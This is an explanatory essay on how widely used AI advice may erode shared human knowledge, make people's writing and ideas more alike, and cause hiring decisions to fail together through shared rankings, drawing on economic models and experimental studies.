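In this example the stock shrinks but never vanishes. Whether it can vanish depends on α, which determines whether people's effort falls faster than the effort needed to hold the stock steady as X gets small. For small X, G(X) is proportional to √X, so by the effort condition e is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). The effort needed is proportional to X². If α is 2 and the stock becomes a hundred times smaller, people's effort falls by a factor of 10, but the effort needed falls by a factor of 10,000, so the stock recovers. If α is 1.2, the same loss reduces people's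 effort by a factor of 100,000, so they no longer do enough to sustain the stock, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

The two powers are equal when α − 1 is 1/4. Below that value, total collapse is locally stable, meaning that a community with very little general knowledge will lose what it has. There may also be a tipping point above which the stock of general knowledge settles at a healthy level and below which it falls to zero. More precise AI raises the tipping point. Past a certain precision, the healthy level disappears, and the community loses all its general knowledge no matter how much it started with.

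An α below 1.25 implies that people respond very strongly to incentives. If the reward for a little more effort fell by 10 percent, they would cut their effort by more than a third. Nobody has measured whether people respond this strongly. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) treat this as the model's key unknown and expect it to differ between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licenses and reputations to protect and can be held liable, so they may keep learning even when a machine answers well. Where effort is only a means to an answer and nobody monitors it, people may drop it quickly.

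### Good choices with a bad total

Nobody in the model makes a mistake, since the AI's advice is as accurate as it appears and each person weighs it correctly. If one person alone worked harder, she would bear the whole burden of the extra effort, and the stock of shared knowledge would grow too little to notice. The problem has the same structure as Pigou's two roads, and here too an AI that followed her informed preferences would give her the same advice.

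In the example, the payoff is the chance of getting both parts right, minus a penalty for effort. Running the example forward until the stock of shared knowledge stops changing shows the effect on later generations.

| AI precision | Effort | Stock X | General part right | Own case right | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.176 | 2.22 | 86% | 72% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 1.62 | 80% | 85% | 0.68 |
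| 3 | 0.017 | 0.84 | 64% | 95% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 41% | 99% | 0.41 |

The first people to get the AI of precision 3 start with a stock of 4, and their payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.91. Their successors end up with a payoff of 0.61, about what they would have had with no AI. At precision 6 the successors are clearly worse off, even though the advice about their own cases is almost perfect.

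The numbers are only an illustration, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the pattern is general under a mild condition on σ². Long-run welfare may rise with AI precision at first, but beyond some finite level of precision, welfare falls, even where total collapse isn't stable. This is because improving advice that is already good adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarcer.

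*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI can leave people worse off, but for a different reason. In its model, AI systems lose accuracy and variety because they train on text that earlier AI systems wrote. A perfect AI would not get worse in this way, so the result counts only partly as a harm of obedient AI. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the advice never deteriorates, but it becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it.

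### Making advice worse on purpose

If more precision can do harm, a regulator might limit it. Acemoglu and colleagues model this limit as random noise added to the AI's advice. For instance, noise with a variance of 2/3 lowers a precision of 3 to 1. Later generations in the example would then get 0.68 instead of 0.61.

The researchers propose two phases for communities that face a tipping point. The first is a moratorium on personalized AI advice, which forces people to learn for themselves until the stock of shared knowledge has recovered. The second is a permanent cap at the level that is best in the long run, which MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, calls the "sweet spot". If the stock is still high, the first phase is unnecessary.

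The cap would make people alive now worse off. In the example, those who start with a stock of 4 would get 0.81 under the cap, compared with 0.91 without it. A patient's treatment could fail because a regulator blurred the advice, and that patient might object to the policy. Such losses don't affect the proof that the policy is optimal, because it averages welfare over an endless future, where any finite period makes no difference to the average.

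Kallel and El Louadi think the policy is also infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and one that did it alone would lose its customers. A worldwide cap would need an agreed measure of accuracy, which has many dimensions, and a way to check compliance across borders. They see more hope in rules for single professions, some of which already restrict the form advice can take, or in usage warnings like those on medicines.

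Noise is a crude tool because a noisy answer is sometimes wrong, whereas GPT Tutor, in the Turkish math trial, gave correct hints. The model measures help by precision alone, with no distinction between a hint and an error, so it may overstate the tradeoff between good advice and learning.

Other remedies leave the AI's advice unchanged. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) proposes a tax on AI in competitive markets, because AI output lowers the quality of the data that everyone later relies on. In concentrated industries it proposes a subsidy instead, because large firms already hold back too much. Acemoglu and colleagues' simplest remedy is to increase the number of people who pool what they learn. This always raises welfare in their model, and it doesn't require anyone to degrade a product. Kallel and El Louadi also favor it, and mention open repositories, professional bodies and universities.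 Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that better alignment in the narrow technical sense can't be the whole answer, and calls for public institutions that reward people for checking claims as well as for making new ones.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, where the engineer might have posted her bug, is the best-documented case. It received about 200,000 questions a month around 2014, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero*. The number declined slowly until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then much faster. By July 2026 it had fallen more than 99 percent from its peak, to the 1,442 reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

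AI did not cause all of that decline, which had begun years earlier. Users also had another reason to leave, according to Techzine, because moderators had a reputation for treating beginners' questions with contempt. To separate out ChatGPT's effect, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi report that, by this comparison, questions fell by about a quarter in the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

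Some of the missing questions were no loss because the community already had many versions of them, as with questions about sorting a list. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that Neha Sharma and Simin Li found the early drop concentrated in common questions. Posts linked to existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while novel questions rose to 40.9 percent of all posts within seven months, their highest share since 2020. But the number of novel questions could still have fallen as the total shrank, and those data end in 2023. At 1,442 questions a month, the site can't be recording many new problems.

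Something similar seems to be happening to Wikipedia. Lyu and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, found that people read and wrote fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This comparison is useful because a general loss of interest in Wikipedia should have affected all areas.

It is harder to show that knowledge has disappeared rather than moved. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may now happen in private chats and company wikis, or end up in the data AI companies use to train their models. In the last case, it could reach other people through the next chatbot, but nobody could look it up or correct it, and the company could charge for it. The engineer may also have used her free afternoon to solve a harder problem and publish the answer. If people generally did that, this mechanism would not deplete shared knowledge, and no study has yet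 settled whether they do.

A perfect AI would not reverse these declines. The chatbots' mistakes may explain some of the harm to students' skills, but programmers stopped asking questions in public because the private answers were good enough, so better answers would give them even less reason to ask publicly.

### Where experts come from

Much professional knowledge isn't written down. Junior lawyers and analysts pick it up by doing simple work alongside skilled colleagues, and AI can now do much of that work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms' automation of entry-level tasks slows long-term growth because novices no longer learn from experts on the job.

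In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) explains why firms would use AI instead of training juniors. They all hire from the same pool of experts, whoever trained them. Suppose that training a junior costs a firm $100,000 more than giving the work to AI, and that the expert she becomes is worth an extra $300,000 to whichever of ten firms employs her later. Together, the firms gain $200,000 by training her. But if she is equally likely to end up at any of them, the firm that pays can expect only $30,000 back, so it uses the AI and hopes that the others will train people.

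Trainees could in principle pay for their own training by accepting low wages, as apprentices once did. That worked partly because an apprentice's simple work was worth something to the master, and AI reduces that value.

Lovett expects the problem only where AI does the tasks on which novices used to learn and schools cannot teach the same things. Nurses and builders, who learn largely with their hands, are less exposed than programmers. He cites labor-market studies that found early-career jobs disappearing in the sectors most exposed to AI, but states that the loss of expertise across a whole profession is a prediction and has not been observed. Such a loss would take years to show because existing experts keep working until they retire.

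Lovett's worry is partly that only experts can check what AI produces. He concedes that the problem would change if AI became fully reliable without human oversight. Even then, a profession would need people who find out new things and know what to ask for. It is unclear how many it would need, but it may be far fewer than it trains today.

### People who live longer than one period

The people in the model are identical, and each lives for a single period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who preserve knowledge. Older people who no longer compete for their own advantage put much of their effort into teaching the young. A retired surgeon who writes a textbook does it to teach others, not to solve a case of her own, so good AI advice gives her no reason to stop.

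Her mathematical point is correct. If some people add to shared knowledge regardless of what the AI does, it can't fall to zero, because even a community with no general knowledge would acquire some in the next period. But it could still decline, possibly to a low level, and even that level would take work to maintain. Today's juniors will be the grandmothers of 2060, and if nobody trains them now, they will have less to pass on.

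Longer lives would also give people a private reason to learn that is missing from the model. In the model, each person faces a new personal case every period, so what they learned about the last one is worthless. A real engineer who learns to debug this year can still do it next year. But the externality would remain, because however long she lived, she would still gain almost nothing from her own addition to the public stock of knowledge.

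The model may be too optimistic in assuming that everyone inherits the whole stock of general knowledge without effort. People have to work to absorb it, and the experiments on learning suggest that many who rely on AI do less of that work. Shared knowledge could then remain intact while fewer people were able to use it.

People may also notice that something is wrong and start learning again. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but in a changing world copiers contribute nothing new, so a population that contains them can end up no better off. Collins and colleagues found that adding an AI to copy from did not resolve the paradox, but letting people relearn for themselves after copying a bad answer did. This safeguard depends on people getting bad answers,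 so a user whose AI is always right about her own case has nothing to prompt her to relearn.

### Knowledge that AI produces itself

The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this its most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, the AI system whose protein structure predictions are now available to every biologist.

By late 2026 the assumption was false in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse*, an October 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof from OpenAI of the Unique Games Conjecture, which settles how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to many optimization problems. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast new algorithm in November for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were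 "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Anyone can use both results, so they are general knowledge in the model's sense.

Acemoglu and colleagues had allowed for this in an extension. They add a constant flow of AI-made knowledge, τsyn, to the pool:

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λG·I·e + τsyn)).

If AI adds any positive flow of knowledge to the shared stock, the stock can no longer fall to zero. More precise personal advice still reduces people's effort and lowers the stock, so the outcome depends on whether AI adds more than this effect removes. In the worked example with an AI of precision 3, keeping the stock at 2.22, its long-run level without AI, takes an inflow of about 1.76 per period. People would supply about 0.23, so AI would have to supply the other 87 percent. If it did, the long-run payoff would be 0.82, compared with 0.61 without AI, and the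 loss from AI would become a large gain.

It is no longer far-fetched that AI could produce new knowledge in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI-made knowledge to be most useful where a machine can check it, as with games, algorithms and formal proofs, and OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a form that a proof checker can verify. Checking is slower in other fields. Finding out whether a treatment helps elderly patients with three other illnesses takes years, and someone has to treat the patients and record what happened. The assumption that new knowledge has to come from people is therefore weak for mathematics and algorithms and more reasonable for much of medicine, law and local affairs, though this may change quickly.

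AI's discoveries also draw on the shared knowledge that people built. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, who are outside experts, accepted another of OpenAI's proofs but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that it had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Mathematicians who publish partly for credit may publish less if they don't get it.

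AI can also help existing knowledge spread, for example by turning a one-off fix into clear documentation. In another extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let the pool grow with AI precision. If the pool grows slowly enough, the stock of shared knowledge still shrinks toward zero as AI advice becomes perfect, but this doesn't necessarily happen if the pool grows fast.

### One source or many

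A community could pool its knowledge through a single AI that learns from everyone and answers everyone. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this can make the community's beliefs less accurate even when nobody learns less.

In a standard model of opinion, each person holds some information and repeatedly moves her view toward the average of the people she listens to, until everyone agrees. Ideally, the final view would give each person's information the same weight, but it usually doesn't. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and connections within a group are ten times as likely as connections between groups. The majority should have 67 percent of the influence on the final view, but it gets 78 percent, because its members mostly hear each other.

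Now an AI joins in. Its output in the next period, a′, is

a′ = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m,

where a is its current output, m is a weighted average of what people believe now, and ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the AI updates. People mix the output into their own views, and the AI then learns from those views. If it updates quickly, it picks up the majority's excess influence and feeds it back. Below a certain value of ρ, essentially no way of weighting the training data improves on having no AI across the whole range of plausible social networks and patterns of use. A slower AI leaves some room for weights that do.

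If each topic has its own local aggregator, such as a town newspaper or a specialized medical model, that learns only from people with first-hand information about the topic, beliefs improve on every topic compared with having no aggregator. Replacing these local aggregators with one global AI makes beliefs worse on at least one topic, because training data weighted toward people who know about the local hospital will underweight those who know about the local factories.

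This result follows partly from the assumptions that the local sources learn only from people who know the subject and that the global AI must use the same training weights for every topic. A real chatbot could give more weight to doctors on medicine and to engineers on bridges, in which case the theorem would not apply. But its developers would need to know whom to trust on each subject, including the many subjects where people with first-hand knowledge write little online.

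## How shared models make people's writing and ideas more alike

An AI that answers everyone can also cause homogenization, researchers' term for a fall in the variety of outputs, ideas or decisions across a population. This can happen even when every user gets a good answer, because an answer that suits one person often suits others.

### One best answer for everyone

Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant for a metaphor about time. Fifty-five would like "time is a river" best, and the other 45 would prefer "time is a pickpocket". Nobody states a preference, so the assistant can't tell who would like which. Its best chance of pleasing each person is to answer "river", so it gives all 100 the same metaphor. If it instead varied its answers in proportion to people's tastes, only about 50 people would get their favorite, rather than 55.

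Language models come to favor one answer for several reasons. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) point out in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that models learn to predict likely next words, which favors common phrasings over rare ones. Their training texts overrepresent wealthy English-speaking populations, so the average they drift toward reflects those populations more than others. Because a few companies supply most of the popular models, the same tendencies reach millions of people.

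Developers then train the model further on example answers and on people's judgments of which answer is better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to favor the more typical of two answers, even when both were equally correct. Measuring people's preferences more accurately would not remove this bias, because people do tend to prefer conventional answers.

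Sometimes the similarity has a specific source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model.

### Measuring variety across people

To compare texts by meaning, researchers turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

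cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The average over all pairs of people describes the group, and a higher average means less variety.

Embeddings also respond to topic, length and tone, so some researchers sort the texts by idea and count the ideas. A plain count gives an idea that one person had the same weight as an idea that ninety people had. The effective number of ideas corrects for this:

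N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of texts that use idea i. Four equally common ideas give an N of 4. If one idea takes 85 percent and three others take 5 percent each, N is only 1.8.

Variety across people can fall even as each person's own work becomes more varied. If ten novelists each set ten books in ten different countries, but all choose the same ten countries, each novelist has a wide range, yet together they cover ten settings instead of a possible hundred. Similarly, if an assistant gives many writers the same synonyms, each writer will use a wider range of words, but their vocabularies will become more alike.

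### How alike the models' answers are

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) located the loss of diversity by testing Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the versions from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, measured how much those answers differed from one another in meaning, and compared the results with the base model's.

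| Version | Change after imitating examples | Change after preference training | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Preference training therefore explains only part of the loss of variety. The Think version had imitated the reasoning of two other models, which probably removed most of its variety before preference training began. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix and lost more of its variety later. In short stories, the Think version's wording was more varied than the base model's (scoring 0.80 versus 0.23), but its meaning was less varied (0.20 versus 0.54). An AI judge still preferred its stories more than 97 percent of the time. Such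 narrowing isn't inevitable, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are too varied on some datasets.

Models from different companies also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, running each request 50 times per model. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Users who switch providers to get a fresh idea may therefore not get one.

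These scores look extreme because answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues give that range as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison. It found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, length and tone. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

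The metaphor about time was one of Jiang and colleagues' main examples. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for one, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers used a river. Answers that offered a single metaphor varied very little, with an effective number of ideas of 1.86. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and might do so just as often if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online to check, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. For story plots, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites work that did compare models with people, and found far less variety in the models' plots.

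### From the model to the writer

People can ignore what a model suggests, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested whether they do in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, which included how likely the story was to become a publishable book.

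| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increases in similarity equal 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range among stories that people wrote alone, which spanned only 8.1 points on that scale. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most from AI, while those who had scored high gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off with AI but the writers together produce a narrower range of stories.

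Using more than one AI assistant may keep people's writing from becoming more alike. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people had five minutes to write each of two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. They worked alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. For a creative essay, for example, one assistant commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure. The researchers had an AI extract three to five key points from every essay and compared the points across writers.

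The essays' average similarity was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Having one assistant or two improved the essays by similar amounts. The difference in similarity between one assistant and none was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one and two was not quite (p = 0.065). Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced usable essays, probably because many of the others were bots. The two assistants were also different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their roles from the effect of the models. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

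*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots that AI had generated while playing ten different characters. The resulting stories were as varied as those that people wrote alone. This suggests that stories become more alike because everyone uses the same assistant in the same configuration, not because of AI help itself.

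One large experiment found that AI increased the variety of people's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire, after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Each new idea became an example for later participants. When people saw many AI examples, their ideas differed more from one another, and this variety grew faster, but the ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI examples made no difference.

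The two experiments differed in how people used AI and in their comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked AI for an idea to build a story on, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw AI ideas and had to come up with their own. Writers without AI in the earlier experiment worked alone, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw only ideas that other participants had just suggested. People who keep reading each other's ideas may end up repeating the same few, and AI could then add ideas from outside the group. If so, AI reduces variety compared with people who think alone but can increase it in a group whose members mostly copy each other.

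### Published writing

The largest non-experimental study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), draws on more than 880,000 texts. The researchers scored each text's complexity and tracked the spread of scores month by month. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the spread declined among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, though it had already been declining among the abstracts. Increases in AI-written text predicted later declines among the Reddit stories and abstracts, but not among the news articles.

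To isolate the effect of AI, they also had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning barely changed, but the variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent in the cases they count as significant. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories. The variance rose when the same model corrected the grammar of abstracts, but that may have been due to chance. All three models are old, and newer ones may edit differently.

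By contrast, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reports that prose did not homogenize at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, in part because vocabulary became more varied. The study analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers published there since 1982. Its length-adjusted measure of vocabulary variety rose 18.9 percent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. But this measure describes the range of words within each paper, which can grow in every paper while the papers become more alike.

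Their most direct measure of similarity across papers is the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two of 25 sampled papers. It averaged 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. AI is a poor explanation for either change, because the rise started three conferences before any authors could have used ChatGPT and the share fell back when use was probably highest.

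The style of the papers still changed more from 2016 to 2026 than over any other ten-year span in the conference's history. "Delve", a word that early chatbots overused, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. So a whole field's writing can shift in the same direction without its members' writing becoming more alike, and the field can drop a habit once readers start to notice it.

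### When models learn from the people they influenced

People publish text that AI helped them write, and developers train later models on it. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out what this loop does to style. Let r be the share of first-person sentences an author would choose on her own, q the share in the model's text, and λ how strongly she conforms to the model, from 0 to 1. Over time, she settles at

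p = (1 − λ) · r + λ · q.

If one author prefers 10 percent, another prefers 50, and the model uses 20, a λ of 0.75 for both authors puts them at 17.5 and 27.5 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 10. If developers keep retraining the model on the two authors' texts, it moves to 30 percent and the authors move to 25 and 35, still 10 points apart. As long as everyone conforms equally, retraining shifts the common style but does not narrow the gap further.

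A personal model can undo the convergence. If each author's model learns only from her own writing, q ends up equal to p. This is possible only if both equal r, so the two authors return to 10 and 50 percent. A model that learns partly from its user and partly from everyone else preserves some of the gap between them.

The loop could do more damage than these equations suggest. A phrase that occurs in one text in 100,000 may be missing from the next batch of training data, and a model that isn't trained on it is unlikely to produce it. Thejaswi and colleagues cite research in which models trained repeatedly on AI text lost the rare parts of the original data in this way.

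The equations also treat r as fixed, but people's own preferences can change. Kosch and colleagues cite a study by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of AI were becoming more common in spontaneous speech on academic podcasts, where no assistant was choosing the words. An admissions officer used to AI prose may also mark down an applicant who writes differently, which gives the next applicant a reason to conform. Thejaswi and colleagues add that people may conform more than is good for the group, because each person ignores how their distinctive style benefits others.

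### Asking for something different

A perfectly obedient AI would give unusual answers to anyone who asked for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested such requests on current models, for instance by telling a model to think of the metaphor that most models would choose and then pick another. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the most effective wordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 34 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. When everyone asks the same model to avoid clichés, many of them may get the same replacement.

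Even a model that handled such requests perfectly would help only the people who made them. A student who needs one metaphor can't see which ones her classmates received, and "time is a river" may suit her essay well.

How much variety is lost when an assistant does exactly what each user asks depends on what people want. If the assistant in the opening example learned each person's taste, it would offer the river to 55 people and the pickpocket to 45, restoring variety without making anyone worse off. It could also choose at random between answers that people like equally, again leaving no one worse off. In Pigou's traffic example, by contrast, someone always has to take the slower road. Giving people what they want conflicts with variety only where most people want the same answer and would do slightly worse with another. No study has measured how common that is.

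### Noise, discovery and voice

Some loss of variety is good because it removes wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to measure how much of the lost variety was among correct answers. For short programming problems, the share was only 38 percent, and the rest of the loss came from eliminating wrong answers. For prompts with exact formatting rules, it was 83 percent, so the model was mostly dropping correct answers.

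Stories aren't correct or incorrect, so Doshi and Hauser's result is harder to judge. The least creative writers improved most, so some of the lost variety may have been weak stories, but the similarity measure can't show whether good ones disappeared too. In practical writing, uniformity often helps. Patients are better off, for example, if every hospital leaflet about a drug explains the dose in the same clear way.

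Variety matters most when a group is searching for something and needs only one success. Suppose each new idea in a field has a 5 percent chance of working, independently of the others. Twenty different ideas give a 64 percent chance that at least one works. If shared assistance makes them so similar that only ten are really different, the chance drops to 40 percent. To bring it back to 64 percent, each of the ten would need a 9.75 percent chance of working, almost double the original. AI could also offset the loss by helping people test more ideas. None of these experiments measured discoveries, so it is unknown whether a rise in similarity from 0.735 to 0.748 would lead to fewer of them.

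Cultural losses can occur even when people aren't looking for a single best answer. Writing carries traces of who wrote it, and Sourati and colleagues tested how well software could identify writers' traits before and after AI polishing. For age group, the software's score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. Other traits, such as gender and political affiliation, became harder to detect, but the software still identified them at well above chance. Part of the drop may have occurred because the software was trained on unpolished texts, and it might do better if trained on polished ones.

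The software was also more likely to classify a polished text as the work of an older person, a man or a Democrat, whoever had written it. A job applicant who fears discrimination may be glad to hide her age. But a psychologist who looks for signs of depression in the way people write could miss it in a patient whose assistant has removed those signs, and a Republican who asked only for better grammar may not want to sound like a Democrat.

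## How shared models make separate decisions fail together

Sharing a model can make people's decisions more alike, as well as their prose. Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share components such as training data. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. Two employers may each gain by switching to the same, more accurate ranking of applicants, yet together hire worse people than if neither had switched.

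### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and each applicant is worth the same to both. Neither firm can observe that worth, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can make its own ranking, whose errors are independent of its rival's, or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top person on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked person still available on its own list.

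Suppose there are three applicants, a star worth 1 and two others worth 0 each. A firm's own ranking puts the star first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. The shared ranking puts her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. Both rankings order the other two at random.

If both firms share, they hire the top two people on one list, so one of them gets the star 80 percent of the time. If both use their own lists, the first firm gets her half the time. When it misses her, the second firm gets her if she is first on its list. It also gets her if she is second and the first firm has already taken the person above her, which has a chance of one half. The total chance is

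0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.825.

| Rankings in use | Firm 1 gets the star | Firm 2 gets the star | Either gets her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| Only firm 1 uses the shared one | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both use the shared one | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Switching to it raises a firm's result from 41.25 to 47.5 percent if the rival uses its own list, and from 38 to 40 percent if the rival uses the shared ranking. So both firms adopt it and end up at 40 percent, below the 41.25 percent they started with. As on Pigou's two roads, each ignores how its choice affects the other. The second firm to adopt gains 2 points but lowers the first firm's result by 7.5.

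The first firm does better with the shared list, which is more accurate. But if that firm uses it and misses the star, a second firm finds her half the time with the same list and 65 percent of the time with its own, less accurate one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list must still be better, on average, than the person ranked second on that list. This makes an independent second opinion worth having. Second, a firm hiring second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because that ranking is more likely to leave good people available. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm does best to adopt, even though the total quality of the people hired would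 be higher if neither firm adopted it.

The proof starts with a shared ranking that is only as accurate as the firms' own. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking would then prefer to use its own. As the shared ranking improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm using its own ranking does worse when its rival uses the shared one than when its rival also uses its own. So at this point, whichever ranking it uses, the firm does worse than if both firms used their own. If the shared ranking is slightly better still, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but their combined total remains lower than if both used their own.

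Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors the rankings contain. They hold for three applicants if the errors follow a normal distribution. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with two firms, the loss is about 4 percent, and in one with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

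The loss also depends on the shared ranking being only somewhat better than the firms' own. If it put the star in the top two more than 82.5 percent of the time, sharing it would work better than using separate lists. An AI that was never wrong would always find her and cause no such loss. But nobody can know how an applicant will perform next year, so an employer can only ask for the best available estimate. Wherever the answer is uncertain like this, the loss can occur even when the AI does exactly what each user asks.

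### How much value the firms can lose

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the firms together get at least half of the best total that the available rankings allow. This bound, a price of anarchy of at most 2, holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. In the small case above, the ratio of the best total to the firms' actual total is 85.5 divided by 80, or about 1.07.

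The argument compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. Suppose the people each firm would hire in the best arrangement include some whom earlier firms have already taken. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the firms together already have that half. Otherwise, the people still available when their firms' turns come account for more than half. Each of those firms could expect to hire someone at least as good as its person in the best arrangement by switching, alone, to the ranking it would use there. Since no firm wants to switch, their actual hires must already be worth at least half of the best total.

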